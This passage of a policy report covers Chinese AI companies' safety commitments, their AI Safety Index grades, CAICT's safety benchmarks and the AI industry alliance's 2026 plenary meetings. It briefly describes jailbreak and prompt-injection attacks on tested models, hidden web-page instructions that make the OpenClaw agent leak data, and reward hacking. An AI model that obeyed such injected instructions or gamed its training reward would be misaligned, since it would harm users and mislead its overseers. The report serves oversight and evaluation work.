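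That entry probably came from Zhipu itself, since it was one of the descriptions companies could choose for their framework in the institute's questionnaire (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Another of the institute's tables from the same month names the frameworks of five Western companies but none for Zhipu. By July 2026 the institute had dropped the claim, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) states that Zhipu has no published framework and that neither do Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never promised one in Seoul. No Chinese signatory seems to have published one since.

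The index is also the main independent rating of companies that signed the Chinese commitments. A panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the grades of the three Chinese companies and, for comparison, those of Anthropic, which ranked first.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
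| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Zhipu and DeepSeek had each received a D in the previous edition, in winter 2025. Low grades are not limited to Chinese companies, since the American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed. The panel gave the Chinese companies some credit. It noted Zhipu's arrangements for responding to incidents and said that Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team. This division is some evidence that Alibaba has kept the part of Commitment I that requires specialised teams.

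The grades mostly don't measure compliance with the Chinese commitments, though. The risk assessment grade depends on tests for dangerous capabilities, external reviews and rewards for people who report flaws, none of which Commitment II requires. A company could red-team every model for errors in medicine and law, as the commitment requires, and still get an F. The information sharing grade is closer to Commitment V, but it also reflects matters such as a company's position on regulation. The index is much better evidence that these companies disclose little about severe risks than that they have broken their commitments to the alliance.

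Publishing a framework does not guarantee good conduct either. The index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain limits. Outsiders could see these changes because the companies had published the pledges. If Zhipu or DeepSeek loosened a private baseline, probably nobody outside the company would know.

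Several signatories have nevertheless taken visible steps in 2026. In February, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* pointed to the stock-market filings of Zhipu and MiniMax as a new source on how the two companies describe safety. Such filings may be more reliable than voluntary disclosures, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Concordia AI's later briefs covered Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, in which access widens step by step, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly.

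In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a new top-level department at ByteDance, whose cloud business is a signatory. The department grew out of a data team, and despite the word "safety" in its name, its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. That work fits Commitment III, on data security, better than the promises on risk assessment and red teaming.

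It is unclear whether the commitments influenced these steps. Moonshot, which had not signed by January 2026, also acted that autumn to limit the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Companies may be responding to regulators, customers or what their own models can now do.

### What a proper check would involve

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct method, scoring companies on promises they had made to the American government. It concludes that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments without waiting to be asked, and that outsiders should be able to verify those disclosures. The Chinese process has gone some way towards the first goal, since CAICT asked for disclosures and published summaries of them, but outsiders can't verify them.

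To assess Commitment II, a checker could ask whether the company red-teamed each model before release and again before each update, who carried out the tests, and whether the tests covered the five sectors listed in the text. For DeepSeek, for example, the checker would look for a dated document that answers these questions for every model released since December 2024. A bare statement that testing took place might earn partial credit, and a report with methods and results would earn full credit. A score of zero would mean that DeepSeek had published no evidence, not necessarily that it had skipped the tests.

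Some of the commitments are too vague to score in this way. Wang and colleagues make recommendations on underspecified promises and on complex supply chains. The first problem arises in Commitment I, which does not define its baselines, and the second in Commitment IV, where it is unclear whose systems are covered.

CAICT could remove much of the difficulty by publishing each company's answers under that company's name. It is less well suited to score them, because it wrote the commitments, manages the alliance that promotes them and certifies products from the same companies. Concordia AI reports that CAICT has tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated most of them medium risk, but such results are weak evidence of the developers' own testing.

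## Safety benchmarks and plenary meetings, 2024 to 2026

CAICT was testing models for safety before it asked companies for commitments. It built the AI Safety Benchmark with the alliance's Safety and Security Governance Committee and published the first results in April 2024. The benchmark is a bank of 400,000 questions in Chinese that covers text, images and video. It has since become part of Fangsheng, CAICT's wider system for evaluating AI products.

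### The first round

The benchmark started with three domains. Science and technology ethics covered bias, insults, public morality, harm to mental and physical health, and "AI consciousness". Data security covered personal privacy and company secrets, and content security covered politically sensitive and illegal material. In mid-2024 CAICT renamed the science and technology ethics domain "social ethics" and the content security domain "bottom lines and red lines".

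The "AI consciousness" category has two parts, "anti-human inclinations" and 权利诉求, or "appeals for rights". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers whether the second is a typo for 权力诉求, "power-seeking", which sounds the same in Chinese. CAICT's graphic contains two other obvious typos, but Chinese legal scholars do write about AI systems asking for rights, so the printed version is probably correct. *Abandoned?*, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, nevertheless uses "appeal for power". Power-seeking is a standard worry in research on loss of control, whereas an AI system that asks for rights might only mislead its users. Under either reading, the test covers only what a model writes, so it could miss a model that writes nothing hostile but behaves badly when it carries out tasks.

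The first round covered eight models. Seven were Chinese, from Alibaba, 360, Zhipu, Baichuan, SenseTime, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The eighth was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Four of these developers later signed the AI Safety Commitments. The models ranged from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so differences in their results could reflect size as much as the developers' attention to safety.

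CAICT asked the models 7,343 questions in 12 categories, including gender bias, pornography, intellectual property, dangerous chemicals and anti-human tendencies. The full benchmark also covers political content, which was not one of the 12. Each model received two scores. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counts refusals as successes.

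Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions well, refuses 20 and answers 10 badly. Its Responsibility Score is 70 percent and its Safety Score is 90 percent. A model that refused every question would have a perfect Safety Score but a Responsibility Score of zero, so comparing the two scores shows how much of a model's safety comes from refusing to answer. Both scores are simple proportions, so a crude stereotype counts as much as instructions for making a poison.

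CAICT published the scores without saying which model received which, so a company can advertise a good score without disclosing a bad one. Experts interviewed for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* said companies take part in CAICT's evaluations largely to impress customers.

### Later rounds, to the end of 2025

CAICT released new results every quarter, a much better record than that of two other Chinese safety benchmarks, according to ChinAI. In August 2024, CAICT added attacks such as jailbreaks, which use special wording to get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, which inserts instructions that override the model's original ones. The fourth-quarter round that year used these kinds of attacks on seven language models and nine models that also handle images.

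The first results of 2025, published on 8 May, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. All 15 models had a hallucination rate above 10 percent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding took the narrow coverage as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), he withdrew the criticism because he had overlooked a detailed test of coding models.

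Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* finds that the results published in 2025 covered less than the 2024 framework, even counting the coding test. They covered hallucination and coding, which leaves out most of the first round's 12 categories, though the coding test went into more depth than any earlier test.

CAICT also worked with Ant Group to test DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found sensitive material in 6 percent of the reasoning. A filter that checked only final answers would miss this. CAICT also reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent under attack, which means it tripled. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether the increase was from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

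### The test of coding models

The alliance had been working on coding models since at least 2 February 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #10* reports that CAICT presented a draft standard for assessing the models' risks that day, at an alliance meeting attended by more than 60 people. CAICT released ratings of 15 open-source models in July 2025 and the full results on 24 November. Neither release has a known link to a plenary meeting.

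Nine of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. CAICT had them write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. It looked both for mistakes, such as faulty code, and for willingness to help with misuse, such as writing malware. Concordia AI gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall ratings | 1 model "controllable risk", 3 low, 9 medium, 2 high |
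| Attempts in which non-experts obtained working attack code | 32.7% |
| Outputs able to cause real harm without any changes | 9.5% |
| Refusals under advanced prompt attacks | Below 40% |
| Malicious rewriting tasks that models resisted | 53.7% |

"Controllable" seems to be the best of the four grades. The results are good evidence that these models had weak safeguards in 2025 and that getting around them took little skill. They are also more useful than a single benchmark score, because they identify writing new code as the most dangerous task. CAICT's medium-risk rating for the models as a group partly hides the high risks it found in that task.

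The ratings are weaker evidence of how much danger the models add, because they don't account for how often the same people could obtain attack code without the models. Working code is also only one step in an attack. In the same period, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere tested seven models on more realistic break-ins. The models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defences. Models have improved a great deal since, so neither set of results is a good guide to current models.

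A good rating may not last long either, since users can retrain open-source models. A bad rating has no automatic consequences, so in the earlier hospital example, a test like this could reveal the danger and the company could still release the model.

### Which risks come first

CAICT's November 2025 report also proposes ranking risks by the severity and likelihood of harm and the maturity of the technology.

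| Priority | Risks | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harms already present in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage; threats of limited scope | Little harm so far, or few people affected |

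This ranking gives a chatbot that leaks data higher priority than an AI system that escapes human control, largely because CAICT considers loss of control unlikely in the near term. Someone who used the same method but expected much more capable systems within a few years could rank loss of control near the top. CAICT does call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia AI was more surprised that the report omits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, since Yu Xiaohui had publicly stressed these dangers.

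CAICT writes that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods but focus on different subjects. It says foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones put more weight on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own 2024 benchmark fits this description. Concordia AI found that it mostly covered ordinary content security, with a few questions on frontier risks. Developers have a strong reason to care about such tests because the government's registration process also checks content.

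This contrast is overstated for Chinese testing as a whole. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench, published in 2024, tests whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. CAICT's description fits the tests that companies need for compliance better than those of research laboratories.

### Version 2.0

The alliance released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 at its 16th plenary meeting, on 3 February 2026. Concordia AI dates CAICT's release to 10 February, so CAICT probably published the details a week after the meeting.

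The new version still tests content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. It adds frontier safety, which includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport, and the safety of agents and the platforms that run them. Concordia AI calls the new version the most comprehensive overhaul so far.

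Less than three months after ranking loss of control as a medium-low priority, CAICT had made it part of its main test system. The two decisions are compatible, since testing is one way to do the monitoring that CAICT had recommended. But including loss of control in the framework doesn't mean that CAICT has run the tests. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. A test with only questions and answers could easily have missed that weakness.

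For the next round, companies could register their products for testing in June and July and receive certificates. Ding selected several tests from the list, including those for coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing models. Concordia AI notes that the categories for the first half of the year cover only part of version 2.0, and that it is unclear when CAICT will test the frontier risks. Companies with weak products can also choose not to register.

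### Plenary meetings in 2025

Available accounts contain no firm date for a plenary meeting in 2025. One may well have taken place, because the February 2026 meeting was the 16th and nobody seems to have documented the 15th.

According to SESEC's summary, the alliance's annual report for 2025 mentions a new Strategic Committee and new working groups on agriculture, smart ports and companies that provide AI applications. The year's main safety work was made public elsewhere, including on the website for company disclosures, at the Shanghai conference where Yu presented the Commitments Framework, and in CAICT's own reports.

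### The 16th plenary: Beijing, 3 February 2026

Gan Xiaobin, the MIIT official who opened the meeting, called manufacturing the primary arena for AI. His first priority was technology, especially AI chips and large models for industry. His second was standards and open-source development, his third was international cooperation, and his last was governance, with new security tools and stronger self-regulation.

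Yu Xiaohui gave the alliance five tasks for 2026. The first was a national platform for testing and validation, and the fifth was stronger self-discipline to support security and governance. He also wanted chip designers and model developers to work more closely together. Wang Jiangping, the former vice minister, explained the government's plan for AI in manufacturing, which has targets for 2027 and five main areas of work, the last of which is security.

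The three speakers listed 14 priorities between them, three of which were mainly about safety or security. Wang also listed "autonomous and controllable" technology, by which he probably meant independence from foreign suppliers, since he was talking about a complete set of Chinese AI technology. The phrase could sound like a safety goal in English, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cautions that Chinese policymakers often use "controllable" to mean national control over technology.

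Safety accounted for a larger share of the six new releases. Besides the benchmark, the alliance published a report on AI security practices in industry and another on governing algorithms, which covers transparency, data protection, fairness and content integrity. The other three were a performance test for AI hardware and software, a plan for using agents in insurance, and a practical guide to applying AI.

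Thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of alliance commitments on agent safety in early February. It is unclear whether they signed at the plenary, because SESEC doesn't list the commitments among the meeting's results and Concordia AI gives no exact date or place for the signing.

### The 17th plenary: Wuhan, 9 April 2026

By the time the alliance met again, the rapid spread of an agent called OpenClaw had made agents a public concern in China. MIIT warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The alliance focused on the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting good practices and running security tests.

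In Wuhan, Yu described data privacy and the abuse of permissions as emerging risks. An agent with access to a user's files and accounts could cause both harms. He said safety work had to advance together with deployment. MIIT's speaker, Du Guangda, put safety governance fourth of five priorities, after industrial applications, computing power and models, and the wider industry.

Most of what SESEC reports from the meeting concerns standards, and it mentions no new safety test or report. Two of the four speakers it names represented standards bodies. Wei Kai spoke for MIIT/TC1, the ministry's AI standards committee, which had issued 23 standards and had another 261 under study or formally proposed. The committee's main subjects included safety governance, robots, the evaluation of large models and the definition of the AI industry. The other body, CCSA TC602, does early research that can lead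 to standards. It agreed to work with the committee and the alliance on a common process, and invited papers. The alliance also opened working groups on AI-native technology, transport and smart devices.

SESEC says the alliance will be a "critical link between industry and MIIT" and will help raise the status of the ministry's standards. The overlap in personnel supports this. Wei Kai heads the alliance's general group and is also secretary-general of MIIT/TC1. Concordia AI reports that in March he became a vice-chair of a new AI safety group at TC260, the main Chinese body for AI safety standards. Companies that work with him in the alliance are therefore dealing with someone who helps run two of the committees that write the standards.

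SESEC also expects the alliance to reduce misunderstandings between companies and the ministry. In the reported speeches, officials mostly tell companies what they want from them. Companies may have more influence in the working groups, where members discuss the technical details.

### The 18th plenary and ethics review: Beijing, 18 August 2026

Gan Xiaobin spoke again in August and set out four priorities, which TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, published from the alliance's account. The first was again chips, this time with brain-inspired computing and "world models", which simulate how an environment behaves. The second included training robots in real workplaces, and the third began with standards. The fourth was safety, as the "guarantee" for the rest. TMTPost's short item covers only Gan's speech, so the alliance may have released work that the item doesn't mention.

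| Plenary | First item in MIIT's list | Standards | Safety in MIIT's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th, February | Chips and industrial models | Part of the second priority | Fourth of four |
| 17th, April | Applications in industry | Subject of two of four reported speeches | Fourth of five |
| 18th, August | Chips and other core technology | Lead the third priority | Fourth of four |

At all three meetings MIIT called manufacturing the main field for AI. Safety's position in a list is only a rough measure of its importance, but these lists leave little doubt that the ministry worked with the alliance mainly on industrial policy.

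The most concrete safety measure in August was a pilot programme for ethics review, in which reviewers examine an AI project for possible harm to people. Gan also promised a fuller system of ethics governance, new technical tools for safety, and safety management throughout an AI system's life.

According to TMTPost, vice minister Ke Jixin had already announced the pilot on 17 July at the World AI Conference, where he grouped it with standards and open-source models rather than with safety. Its legal basis is an earlier set of trial measures on ethics review. Zhu (2026) reported in April, in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, that MIIT and nine other agencies had issued them. The measures single out, among other things, systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, mental state or health.

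On 26 August another vice minister, Xin Guobin, said that MIIT was organising ethics review and related services in several cities (Beijing Daily, 2026). The published remarks don't name the cities or explain what happens to a project that fails review. Still, ethics review is backed by government rules, unlike the AI Safety Commitments. The alliance's 2019 draft pledge would have committed companies to such reviews.

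No 19th plenary seems to have taken place by early December 2026. The alliance has continued its work through its committees, and on 3 September it founded one for the entertainment industry. 财经网's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026) describes a meeting of nearly 200 people about copyright, the labelling of AI-generated content and performers' rights to their own likeness. Shi Lin, who directs the safety governance department of CAICT's AI research institute, presented the work plan, and the core members include the signatories Volcano Engine, SenseTime and MiniMax.
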